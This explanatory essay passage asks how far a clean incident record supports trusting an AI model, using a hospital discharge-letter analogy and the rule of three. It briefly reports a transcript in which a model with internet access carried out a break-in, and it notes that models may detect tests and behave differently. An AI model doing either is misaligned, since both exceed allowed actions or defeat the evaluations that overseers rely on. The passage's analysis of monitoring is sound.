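How much a record of incidents shows depends on how thoroughly people searched for them. If a hospital uses 30,000 letters without a reported serious error, the rule of three puts the rate of reported errors below 1 in 10,000. If staff notice and report only a tenth of serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. One transcript in that set contained a break-in from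 January 2026, which the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. An aspirin tablet has the same active ingredient as the ones in the trial, and being in a trial doesn't change how it works. But a developer can replace a model with a new version, users can give it new tasks, and the model may detect a test and behave differently. A good record therefore supports relying on the same version for similar work, and the hospital has to collect new evidence when the version or the work changes.

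Relying on a model without understanding it is easiest to justify when mistakes do limited damage and someone finds them soon enough to act. Drafting discharge letters can meet those conditions if doctors actually check the drafts. An agent with broad access to important systems may not meet them. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the agent would have to run without failure for a very long time before its record could show that the risk is low enough, and the risk would be present throughout.
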